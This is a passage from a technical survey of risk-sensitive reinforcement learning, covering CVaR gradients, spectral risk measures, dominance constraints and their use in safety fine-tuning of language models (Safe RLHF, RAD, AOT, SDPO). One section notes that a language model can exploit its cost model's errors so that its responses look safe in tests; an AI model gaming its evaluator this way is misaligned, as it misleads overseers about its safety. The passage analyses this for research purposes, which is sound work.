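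The number of quantiles limits how rare a disaster the algorithm can represent. Martin and colleagues used 16 quantiles per distribution in one of their tests. With 16 evenly spaced levels, the lowest is the midpoint of the first sixteenth, or about 3.1%. All 16 quantiles would then be 10 for robot D, and also for robot B, which fails in 3% of episodes. The algorithm needs at least 500 levels for the lowest to reach D's collision rate of 0.1%, and the agent must also have experienced enough collisions to learn from.

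*Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2026) points out that applying a fixed risk measure at every step does not necessarily optimize either the static or the nested version of that measure. For example, an agent that picks the action with the highest CVaR in each state may not optimize either version of CVaR. This is the time-consistency problem again, and better distribution estimates do not solve it.

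### How a policy gradient for CVaR works

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the probability π(a|s) of each action changes smoothly with them. For one episode, let g be the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over all the steps. Moving θ in the direction g makes the actions of that episode more likely. The slope of the expected return is

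∇E[Z] = E[Z · g],

so each episode pulls the parameters in its own direction, in proportion to its return. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out and the algorithm never needs to know them. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, averages Z · g over a batch of episodes and takes a small step.

For CVaR, one can start from its optimization form, t − (1/α)E[max(t − Z, 0)]. At the best t, which is the value-at-risk, a small change in t makes no difference to the score. Only the effect of θ on the expectation remains:

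∇CVaR_α = −(1/α) E[max(t − Z, 0) · g].

An episode that returns t or more has a weight of zero. At α = 5%, at least 950 episodes in a batch of 1,000 therefore do not affect the direction of the update, although the agent had to run them all. The estimate is noisy because it relies on the remaining 50 or fewer. At α = 0.1%, the same batch contains a single episode from the tail.

The gradient can also vanish. Suppose that early in training a robot fails in half of its episodes, and each failed episode returns 0. The worst 5% of episodes then all return 0, so t is 0, no episode falls below it, and the gradient is zero. CVaR at 5% is 0 at any failure rate of 5% or more, so reducing failures from 50% to 6% does not improve it. A designer could start training with a high α and lower it gradually, but would then have to choose a schedule as well as a risk level.

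### Giving every episode some weight

A spectral risk measure avoids the vanishing gradient if it puts some weight on every quantile. Moghimi and Ku train policies on such measures with the help of a concave function h. They use the fact that a spectral score is the highest value, over a set of such functions, of E[h(Z)] plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

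1. Keep h fixed and improve the policy's expected value of h(Z). The state includes the reward so far and the accumulated discount, for the reasons given in the previous section.
2. Keep the policy fixed, read its return distribution from the learned quantiles, and compute the best h for that distribution.

The slope of the best h at a return z is φ(F(z)), the spectral weight at the rank of that return. For a score that is half the mean and half CVaR at 5%, the slope is 10.5 in the worst 5% of episodes and 0.5 in all others. Because the slope is never zero, the robot that fails half the time gets some credit for every success. If each policy step is an improvement, the score cannot fall from one round to the next. Moghimi and Ku prove convergence for finitely many states and actions.

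Their tests include trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and movement tasks in which each step above a speed limit carries a 70-point penalty with probability 0.1. They report that their algorithms consistently outperformed existing risk-sensitive methods, whether the agent collected its own data or learned from a fixed dataset.

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, use ranks instead of estimated quantiles. Their objective is the expected score of a group of k episodes, where the score is a weighted average of the group's sorted returns. For example, putting all the weight on the worst of 20 returns roughly approximates CVaR at 5%. From a batch of N episodes, the algorithm computes the average score of all groups of k. An episode's weight in the gradient depends on the difference in average score between groups that contain it and groups that don't.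 Computing all the weights requires sorting the batch only once and takes about a millisecond for 10,000 episodes.

For a batch of four episodes, the weights on g are as follows.

| Return of the episode | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient, α = 50% | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst of k = 2 | −13.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Both methods make the failed episode less likely, but the rank-based method also learns from the other three.

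The rank-based method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected average of the worst returns in k episodes, a spectral risk measure that differs from CVaR. Robot B has a CVaR of 4 at 5%. Its expected worst return in 20 episodes is 5.4, and the expected average of its five worst returns in 100 episodes is 4.25, so a larger k gives a closer match. Parmas and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional problem where they could compute the gradient of CVaR at 20% exactly. Increasing k reduced the bias but made the estimates noisier. Most of their larger tests use language models and reward the best of several answers, so they provide little evidence about protection against the worst ones.

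Neither method can learn from disasters missing from the data. In 90% of batches of 100 episodes, robot D has no collision, so every weight based on its returns is zero.

### Scoring single steps

Rare episodes matter less if the algorithm measures risk over steps instead of whole episodes. Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the scores of individual steps, pooled over time and over episodes. For a fixed t, the formula for CVaR then becomes an average over steps, so the algorithm can include it in an ordinary reward. They train the policy on this reward with a standard algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), while an outer loop adjusts t and the penalty for exceeding the limit.

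They compared the result with unconstrained PPO on four navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes, after 5 to 10 million training steps.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Return, PPO | Return, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
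| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constraint reduced the measured cost to zero on every task, but on the Button task it also eliminated most of the return. Only ten episodes were checked, and a policy that has a violation in one of every ten or twenty episodes on average could still complete ten without one. Because the baseline had no constraint, we cannot tell from the comparison whether a cap on expected cost would have done as well.

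A limit on single steps also ignores whether harmful steps cluster in the same episodes. Suppose episodes last ten steps. One policy does one unit of damage at one step of every episode, and another does one unit at all ten steps of every tenth episode. Damage occurs at 10% of steps under both policies, so any score computed on single steps is the same for both. But total damage in the worst tenth of episodes averages one unit per episode under the first policy and ten under the second.

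### Requiring dominance over a benchmark

The methods so far need a risk level or a weighting function. In 2003, Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński proposed maximizing an objective subject to the constraint that the outcome X dominates a benchmark Y at second order. This is equivalent to one constraint for each target t, requiring the average shortfall S_X(t) to be no larger than S_Y(t).

An expected-cost cap needs a single penalty λ. Here each target gets its own penalty μ(t) ≥ 0, and the objective becomes

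E[X] − ∫ μ(t) [S_X(t) − S_Y(t)] dt.

This expression is the *Lagrangian* of the problem, and the penalties are its *multipliers*. Now define

u(z) = −∫ μ(t) max(t − z, 0) dt.

The function u never decreases and is concave, because it is a weighted mixture of the utilities of people with fixed targets. The objective is then

E[X] + E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)].

The multipliers thus add up to a utility function, u. The algorithm chooses the policy to maximize this expression and u to minimize it, so u represents the evaluator who objects most to the policy. Dai and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against the worst-case utility function. At the solution, only targets where X and Y have equal average shortfalls can have nonzero multipliers.

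Suppose an operator runs robot D in a fraction w of episodes and robot B in the rest. The benchmark is an older robot that crashes in one episode out of 4,000, for a return of −400, returns 0 in 4% of episodes and returns 10 in the rest. At a target of 0, the average shortfall is 0.2w for the mixture and 0.1 for the older robot. D has the higher mean, so the operator wants w as large as possible, but the mixture's shortfall can't exceed the older robot's, which limits w to 0.5. The mixture has the smaller shortfall at every other relevant target, so only the target of 0 carries a penalty. Per unit of w, the mean rises by 0.09 and the shortfall by 0.2, so the penalty per unit of shortfall is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45.

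Adding u to the return therefore multiplies every loss by 1.45, which gives the utility of the evaluator from the first section who is indifferent between B and D. The factor 1.45 follows from the benchmark and the available robots, so nobody had to choose it. But an algorithm that only maximized this utility could return B, D or any mixture of them. It still needs the constraint to find the right share of each.

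Computation has been the main obstacle. According to Dai and colleagues, the standard approach rewrites a second-order constraint using extra variables, whose number grows with the square of the number of outcomes. For 1,000 sampled returns, that is about a million variables. Their solver draws a batch of samples, sorts it to find the target with the largest violation, changes the decision to reduce that violation, and repeats. For a first-order constraint, u can be any function that never decreases, including one with jumps. Jumps have no useful slope, so the solver replaces them with smooth steps.

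In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain (2012) apply the idea to decision processes that run forever. They describe a policy by its *occupation measure*, the long-run share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The average reward and the average shortfall at each target are both linear in these shares, so the problem is a linear program, although a continuous benchmark gives it infinitely many constraints. Its multipliers again form a concave utility function u. The optimal policy satisfies a Bellman equation in which u(z) is added to the ordinary reward, where z is the score that the constraint covers.

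The utility can be applied at each step because Haskell and Jain constrain the long-run distribution of single-step scores. Like the method of Lee and colleagues, their constraint therefore doesn't account for whether bad steps cluster together. One could instead constrain the return of an episode by adding the reward so far to the state, so that the final state includes the return. The problem would remain linear but could become far larger.

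### Dominance as a rule for collecting data

Martin and colleagues introduced second-order dominance to distributional reinforcement learning in 2020, but used it only to choose the agent's actions while it gathers training data. In each state, the agent compares the learned return distributions of its actions by their partial sums. If one action dominates all the others, the agent takes it. Otherwise it picks at random among the actions with the highest mean. The *target policy*, which the agent is learning, always takes an action with the highest mean.

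A dominant action's mean is at least as high as that of any other action, so with exact comparisons this rule only breaks ties between actions with the highest mean. Martin and colleagues expect such ties when numbers have limited precision or when the algorithm treats close means as equal. For the delivery task, the target policy would be D.

They tested the rule on a small grid with a cliff, where two routes have the same average value. Rewards on the top route are fixed, while those on the bottom route vary randomly by about 0.001. They averaged step counts and returns over 50 trials. The agent that used dominance usually took the top route. An agent that chose the action with the highest mean, apart from occasional random moves, took the bottom one. They also compared dominance with CVaR at 5%, 25% and 45% as rules for collecting data. The CVaR agents explored more early in training,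 and the dominance agent fell off the cliff much less often.

The dominance agent's fewer falls during training are a benefit, but they are weak evidence that dominance handles risk better than CVaR. Only the CVaR agents could choose actions with a lower mean, so the dominance agent may have fallen less partly because it wandered less. The test also used one small grid with almost no randomness in the rewards, so it does not show how the rule would handle rare disasters.

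### Moving to a policy that dominates the current one

Cen and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) use dominance to train the policy itself. As described earlier, their algorithm switches to a candidate only when the violation Ω is negative by a margin. To improve a candidate, the algorithm runs it and the current policy, sorts their returns together, and finds the target, within a fixed range, where the candidate's average shortfall compares worst with the current policy's. It then takes a policy-gradient step that reduces the candidate's shortfall at that target. After each switch, the search starts again. If no candidate succeeds within a set number of steps, the algorithm stops.

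Each step resembles a CVaR gradient because only episodes with returns below the chosen target have any weight. But the target changes from step to step, so more episodes count when the candidate policy's weakness is among ordinary returns.

Cen and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the tolerance. The proof assumes that the outcome is a concave function of the parameters for every random draw. A portfolio meets this condition because its return is a weighted sum. A neural network policy generally does not, so the guarantee does not cover the usual case in reinforcement learning.

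Their cliff-walking test gives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and the agent sometimes slips and moves in a random direction. They set the slip probability and the discount factor so that a short route near the cliff and a longer, safer one have similar average returns. The dominance method's policy had an average return of 0.484, compared with 0.479 for REINFORCE, and fell less often. Its average shortfall was also lower across the targets shown, so it dominated the REINFORCE policy at second order on the sampled returns.

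The near-tie in average returns matters here, because no safer policy could have dominated a short route that was clearly better on average.

The range of targets also affects which policies the algorithm can choose. If it ran from 5 to 10, the algorithm could replace robot A with D, because D has the smaller average shortfall at every target in that range (0.205 against 0.25 at a target of 5, and 0.21 against 0.5 at 10). D's collisions outweigh its extra deliveries only at targets below about 4.1. A designer who wants the algorithm to take A's better worst outcome into account must include those lower targets.

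### Several objectives at once

Safety and performance often have separate scores, so each episode produces a list of returns. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes an algorithm that computes a set of policies, using strict first-order dominance to decide which ones belong, but does not choose among them. In *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026) instead improve a single policy without first combining the objectives into one number.

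The ORDO algorithm compares policies by the probability that all the scores are low together. For two scores, this probability is P(Z₁ ≤ x and Z₂ ≤ y), and at first order the better policy has the lower probability for every x and y. Higher-order comparisons use integrals of this function. Like the method of Cen and colleagues, ORDO reduces the worst violation relative to the current policy. It also smooths the kinks in the shortfall functions to make the gradients more stable.

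This order includes a judgment about how the objectives combine. Suppose policy P is good at both delivery and safety in half of its episodes and bad at both in the rest. Policy Q is good only at delivery in half of its episodes and only at safety in the rest. The two policies have the same distribution for each score, but Q dominates P because it is never bad at both. An operator who needs a delivery to be both safe and on time would still choose P, because Q never achieves both.

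Kaya and colleagues show that, under some regularity assumptions, ORDO reaches a policy certified as nearly undominated, meaning that no policy in the class improves on it by more than ε. ORDO measures the worst violation, so an improvement counts only as much as its smallest advantage over the range of comparison. Suppose there were one objective and a perfect robot that always returned 10 were available. It would dominate D, but at a target of −190 its average shortfall would be only 0.01 lower than D's. If the range started there and ε were 0.02, D would still receive the certificate. A small enough ε would reveal the difference. But if B and C were the only alternatives, D would receive the certificate even with ε = 0, because neither dominates it.

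## Dominance constraints in the training of language models

Tasks in which an agent can fall off a cliff suit tests of dominance training because a fall has an obvious score. For language models, developers first train other models to score harmful answers, because these have no obvious score.

A language model is a policy. The user's text, or *prompt*, is the starting state, each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a finished response is an episode. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* r learns to predict their preferences by scoring each response. The predicted probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), so a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to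 produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Safe RLHF

One score cannot easily cover both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. (This is a different group from the Dai and colleagues who built the dominance solver.) The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings train a *cost model*. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, and the cost model is trained to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

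The original aim was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Guaranteeing this for every response a model might give is hard, so Dai, Pan and colleagues settled for a cap on the average:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is the prompt, y the response and c the cost. As before, a multiplier λ enforces the cap. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it discourages strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

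Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses that annotators judged harmful from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such human judgments, also shows that Safe RLHF shifted Alpaca-7B's cost distribution towards lower costs. A cap on the average cost can therefore improve much of the distribution, but does not guarantee this.

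Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average cost. Negative costs make this problem worse than it was in the navigation tasks, where a low average limited how often high costs could occur. If half of a model's responses have a cost of 40 and the other half a cost of −60, its average cost is −10, so it meets a cap of −10 although half of its responses are harmful.

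*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so developers don't need to retrain the model. However, a balance between average reward and average cost still allows low-cost responses to offset high-cost ones.

### Measuring improvement at every quantile

Chittepu and colleagues replace the cap with a comparison of two whole cost distributions, the new model's and the reference model's. They call their method *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance*, or RAD. For costs, the new model dominates at first order if its cost is no higher than the reference's at every quantile. Since first-order dominance leaves many pairs unranked, RAD uses the sum of the improvements instead:

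G = ∫_0^1 max(q_ref(p) − q_new(p), 0) dp.

The method maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to G ≥ κ. When κ is positive, the model must differ from the reference, whereas an exact copy of the reference would satisfy plain dominance.

Suppose each model has four equally likely costs. The last column shows a bonus that RAD adds to the reward during training.

| Rank | Reference cost | New cost | Improvement | Bonus for a response with the new cost |
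|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.75λ |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.5λ |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.25λ |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The improvements add up to 15, so G is 15/4 = 3.75. The increase from 30 to 60 doesn't reduce it.

To get a smooth gradient, Chittepu and colleagues rewrite G as a problem in *optimal transport*, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Moving probability from a new cost x to a reference cost y has a penalty of max(y − x, 0), so upward moves are penalized by their length and downward moves are not penalized. Because this penalty is a convex function of y − x, one optimal plan pairs the costs in order, lowest with lowest, and its total penalty is G. In the table, pairing −5 with 0 and 5 with 10 gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10. Swapping the partners would raise it to 15 + 0 = 15.

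Sorting the two lists is enough to compute G, but the best pairing can change abruptly when a cost changes slightly. RAD therefore adds a small term that favors spreading each cost over several partners, which makes the best plan unique and the gradient smooth. The *Sinkhorn algorithm* finds this plan. It fills a grid with e^(−price/χ), where χ sets the amount of smoothing, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to the right probability. Chittepu and colleagues set χ to 0.01.

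### How the gradient treats a harmful response

The gradient of G has two parts. The first is the effect of each quantile on G. With N quantiles and no smoothing, lowering a quantile that is already better than the reference raises G by 1/N per point. Lowering one that is worse than the reference has no effect until it gets below the reference.

The second part is the effect of the model's parameters θ on each quantile. The exact slope of a cost quantile q is −∇F(q)/f(q), where F(q) is the probability of a cost of at most q and f(q) is the density of costs there. The density is unknown, so Chittepu and colleagues drop it. This makes the gradient easier to estimate but reduces the tail's influence on it, because the density is low in the tail and dividing by it would make the slope large.

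The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which each response receives its reward plus a bonus. The bonus is λ times the share of quantiles that are better than the reference and at least as high as the response's cost. In the table, three quantiles count toward the bonus for a response costing −5 and none count for one costing 60, so training discourages the response costing 60. But a response costing 600 would also receive no bonus, because the bonus is zero for any cost above the highest improved quantile, however severe.

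### Weighting the quantiles

Uniform weights can reward the wrong improvements. If the safest 90% of responses become 12 points cheaper and the harmful tenth stays the same, G is 10.8, enough to meet a requirement of 10. RAD can instead multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight w(p):

G_w = ∫_0^1 w(p) max(q_ref(p) − q_new(p), 0) dp.

The weights can come from any spectral risk measure, including the mean and CVaR. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the improvement to the safest 90% would have zero weight.

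Other choices lie in between. Linear weights, w(p) = 2p, put 19% of the total on the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues tested power and exponential weights that put about 27% there. They also tested a VaR version centred on the 90% quantile, spreading the weight over neighbouring quantiles to make training possible.

### What the constraint guarantees

A large G means that some quantiles improved a lot, but others may have become worse. The *reverse gap* measures this:

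G′ = ∫_0^1 max(q_new(p) − q_ref(p), 0) dp.

The new model dominates the reference exactly when G′ is zero, but RAD constrains only G. Chittepu and colleagues show that G − G′ equals the fall in average cost or, with weights, the fall in the corresponding risk measure.

Suppose the reference's cost is 0 or 30 with equal probability, and the new model's cost is 0 in 99% of cases and 500 in the other 1%. Between the 50% and 99% quantiles, the new model's cost is 30 lower, so G is 0.49 × 30 = 14.7, and the model meets a requirement of 10. In the last 1%, its cost is 470 higher, so G′ is 0.01 × 470 = 4.7. The average cost falls from 15 to 5, but the average in the worst 10% of cases rises from 30 to 50.

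CVaR weights do not prevent this. With all the weight on the worst 10% of outcomes, the gap is 10 × 0.09 × 30 = 27, which still passes, while the reverse gap is 10 × 0.01 × 470 = 47. The difference, 27 − 47 = −20, corresponds to the rise in CVaR from 30 to 50.

The model would also satisfy the constraint if the rare cost were 5,000, since G would still be 14.7. Its average cost would then be 50, so it would fail a cap set 10 points below the reference average. In this respect RAD's constraint is weaker than the cap it replaces. Once G stays above κ, the multiplier λ also falls towards zero, and so does the bonus that discouraged costly responses.

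Chittepu and colleagues state the condition that their guarantee needs. If G_w is at least κ, then

risk of the new model ≤ risk of the reference − κ + G′_w,

so the risk falls by at least κ when the reverse gap vanishes. In the example with CVaR weights, the formula only guarantees a risk of at most 30 − 10 + 47 = 67. Their reply is that the reverse gap shrinks during training and typically approaches zero near convergence.

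This is plausible when harmful responses bring no extra reward, because the bonus discourages all costly responses. But a rare harmful answer might earn a higher reward, and the constraint would not then force the reverse gap down. The reported results are differences between the two gaps, which can be large and positive even if the reverse gap is not close to zero. A second constraint, G′ ≤ ε, would address this problem. With ε = 1 it would reject the example, and a positive ε avoids the paralysis caused by forbidding any increase in the worst outcome.

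Even full dominance would have another limitation, because RAD pools the costs of all prompts. Suppose users ask about insults and poisons equally often. The reference model's answers have a cost of 30 on insults and 0 on poisons, while the new model's answers have a cost of 0 on insults and 30 on poisons. The pooled distributions are identical, so each model dominates the other, although a developer might care a great deal about which questions get harmful answers.

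### Results on a small language model

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it to follow instructions to produce the reference model, then trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They set κ to 10 and the cap for Safe RLHF to −10 because the reference model's average cost was about 0. They ran each version with three random seeds.

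The table gives the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe, with standard deviations across seeds. It also gives results on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, where GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two responses.

| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – |
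| RAD, uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

The weighting in the last row also favours the tail and comes from insurance. The reference model gave safe responses 55% of the time, and every method improved on it greatly. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models beat both baselines, but the uniform and VaR versions had lower average shares than Safe RLHF, so the advantage appears only with weights that favour the tail. This suggests the choice of weights matters more than the switch from an average to a dominance-style constraint.

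The CVaR version had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF in the worst 10% but a higher average cost overall. It also had a higher share of safe responses, which fits the earlier point about offsetting, since Safe RLHF can lower its average cost by making safe responses even safer. But more often than not, the reward model rated the CVaR version's answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The uniform, power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

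The same cost model that guided training also determined the shares of safe responses. A language model can learn to exploit its cost model's errors, and those errors then make its responses look safe in the test. For comparison, the combined cost model of Dai, Pan and colleagues classified about 86% of test responses correctly. A cost model with that error rate is a weak basis for distinguishing a 93% share of safe responses from a 97% share.

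HarmBench avoids this problem by using new prompts and a different judge. The power and exponential versions won clearly more often than they lost. The CVaR version led Safe RLHF by only 3.7 points, while its win and loss rates varied by 7 or 8 points between seeds. Neither test directly measures how harmful the worst responses are. A model could have a 99% win rate by being slightly more polite on 99 prompts, even if it lost on the hundredth by explaining how to make a poison.

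### Risk limits for each prompt

*Risk-averse RLHF*, a 2024 method that Liu and colleagues build on, avoids RAD's pooling by scoring each prompt separately. If Z is a response's reward minus its KL penalty, the objective is CVaR_α(Z) averaged over prompts. Each prompt's tail contains only the worst responses to that prompt, so a good answer about insults can't replace a bad one about poisons in the tail.

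Averaging the CVaRs of individual prompts can also make severe failures on a few prompts look mild. Suppose one prompt in 100 always gets a response scored −100, and all the others get 0. The average of the CVaRs is −1 at every α, but the CVaR of the pooled responses is −100 at the 1% level. A developer worried about a few dangerous topics may prefer the pooled measure, or a separate limit for each topic.

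Risk-averse RLHF also fixes α before training. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an extra input, so the same model can run with a small α in a medical service and a larger α in a creative-writing tool. During training, each prompt is paired with a random α, and a small network predicts the threshold t in the optimization form of CVaR. Another small network turns α into weights for mixing several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters.

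They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the loss at an untrained level of α is bounded by the error at the trained levels and the spacing between those levels. In their tests, the single model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level, and changing the parameters controlled risk more reliably than writing α into the prompt. The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, with further tests on models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. The method makes α easy to change, but somebody still has to decide who may choose it, because a user looking for harmful answers would choose the least cautious setting.

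*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) also compares two models on the same prompts. The aim is to fine-tune a model on new data without damaging its safe behaviour. For each of a set of prompts with known safe answers, let Δ be the fall in the log-probability of that answer compared with the reference model. Entesari and Fazlyab require Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

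A count of violations has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoother function that is never lower than the count. One option is an exponential, which turns the requirement into a limit on entropic risk. The experiments use the ramp max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to 10·max(Δ, 0). The ramp's average must be at most 0.05, so the average of max(Δ, 0) must be at most 0.005. The average Δ in the worst 5% of examples is then at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, by the optimization form of CVaR with a threshold of 0.

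This limit is similar to the limit on the reverse gap that RAD lacks. It counts only what got worse, so improvements on easy prompts cannot offset damage elsewhere. It also matches examples by prompt instead of by rank. If a training step would break the limit, the algorithm changes the step just enough to stay within it. Entesari and Fazlyab report that, in tests where half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, their method performed better than seven existing defences on three models. However, Δ measures the probability of a known safe answer, and a fall in that probability does not show how harmful the alternatives are.

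### Dominance of preferred over rejected responses

Chittepu and colleagues took the transport form of dominance from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to rewards. That paper starts from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the change in its log-probability from the reference model, and raises the preferred response's score above the rejected one's for each prompt.

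AOT, the method of Melnyk and colleagues, instead aims to make the distribution of scores over all preferred responses dominate the distribution over all rejected responses at first order. It sorts both lists of scores and penalizes each rank at which the preferred score does not exceed the rejected score by a large enough margin. The two lists can come from different prompts, so AOT also works with data in which each prompt has only one response, labelled good or bad.

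One list can dominate the other even if the preferred response does not score higher on every prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected response scores 2 on one prompt, and they score 3 and 0 on another. The sorted scores are 1 and 3 for the preferred responses and 0 and 2 for the rejected ones, so the preferred responses dominate despite the wrong order on the first prompt.

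AOT penalizes violations of dominance, while RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement. One of AOT's penalties squares the violation at each rank. In the cost example, with a margin of zero, this penalty would be 0.01 × 470² = 2,209, and almost all of it would disappear if the rare cost fell from 500 to near 30. Such a penalty would therefore respond to the severity of the rare cost, whereas RAD's gap does not.

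In the experiments, AOT raised Merlinite-7B's score on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge answer quality, from 17.1% to 31.3%, while DPO raised it to 27.4%. The methods differed little on other benchmarks. These results are evidence about helpfulness rather than protection against rare harm, because AOT compares two sets of existing responses and does not measure how harmful the trained model's own responses are. Melnyk and colleagues say that alignment with AOT is not enough to make a deployed model safe.

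### Risk at every token

A response consists of many tokens, so a designer can also apply a nested risk measure token by token. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with CVaR and the entropic risk measure. The method first trains the model for helpfulness and then adjusts it for safety, so it doesn't need to update a multiplier from noisy estimates during training.

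Nested caution compounds with the length of the response. Even at α = 99%, where CVaR is almost the plain average, the adversary in its dual form can multiply probabilities by about 1.65 over 50 tokens and 150 over 500. A setting that is mild for a short reply could therefore be extreme for a long one.

The loss function in this method also measures a different risk from the one RAD measures. Its risk term sums, over tokens, a risk measure of the log-ratio between the helpful model's probabilities and those of the model in training. The loss accounts for harm through pairs of responses in which annotators marked one as safer. A pair shows which response is worse but not by how much, so a mild insult and a recipe for poison can have the same weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues had earlier used a similar term in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, where the stated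 risk is drift from the reference model, which can reduce the model's ability.

They report that the stepwise method was both helpful and safe, and that it suppressed rare harmful responses. The safety test on single answers used 83 prompts designed to provoke harm, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers. This number of prompts is enough to find common failures but too small to learn much about rare ones.

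### Dominance for every user

All these methods use one score for everybody. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) considers users who rank the same outputs differently. A new policy dominates the old one for a user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. This is first-order dominance with the outputs ordered by that ranking. The paper's method, SDPO, requires this dominance for every user.

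Suppose one user ranks three outputs a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them b, a, c. Moving probability from c to a or b helps both users. Moving it from a to b would harm the first user, so SDPO does not allow it. To build a target policy, the algorithm goes through the users in random order and moves some probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that all users rank below it.

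Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated robot that moves across a plane, not on a language model. The two users both prefer short paths, but only one wants to avoid certain grey areas of the plane. The table gives each user's gain in reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward.

| Method | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the users' true rewards | 0.843 | −0.404 |
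| Self-play on preferences | 1.800 | −0.223 |
| SDPO | 0.620 | 0.438 |

Only SDPO helped both users, although self-play had the larger total gain. With SDPO, 100% of sampled paths for the first user and 98.8% for the second could each be paired with a different path from the old policy that the user liked less. With self-play, the figure for the second user was 41.0%.

If everyone ranks a catastrophic output last, this rule never allows its probability to rise, whereas RAD's constraint can. But because the rule requires agreement, it can also prevent training from making a bad output less likely. If one user ranks instructions for making a weapon above a refusal, SDPO cannot move probability from the instructions to the refusal. To allow that shift, a developer would have to exclude that user's ranking or use a separate cost that no user can veto.

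## Judging dominance from limited data

Developers can test a robot or a language model on only a finite number of episodes. Suppose a tester runs robots D and A for 1,000 episodes each. A's sample contains about 50 failures. There is a 37% chance that D has no collisions and all its returns are 10. In that case, D's sample dominates A's at first order, although D's true return distribution does not dominate A's at first or second order. D's sample also dominates any likely sample from B or C, so a tester who relied only on the samples would deploy D, even though it is the only robot that hits people.

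### How much a sample reveals about the tail

A *confidence band* puts a margin around the sample's distribution function F_n that is wide enough to contain the true function F in, say, 95% of experiments. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a margin for any distribution. With n independent episodes,

P(max over z of |F_n(z) − F(z)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

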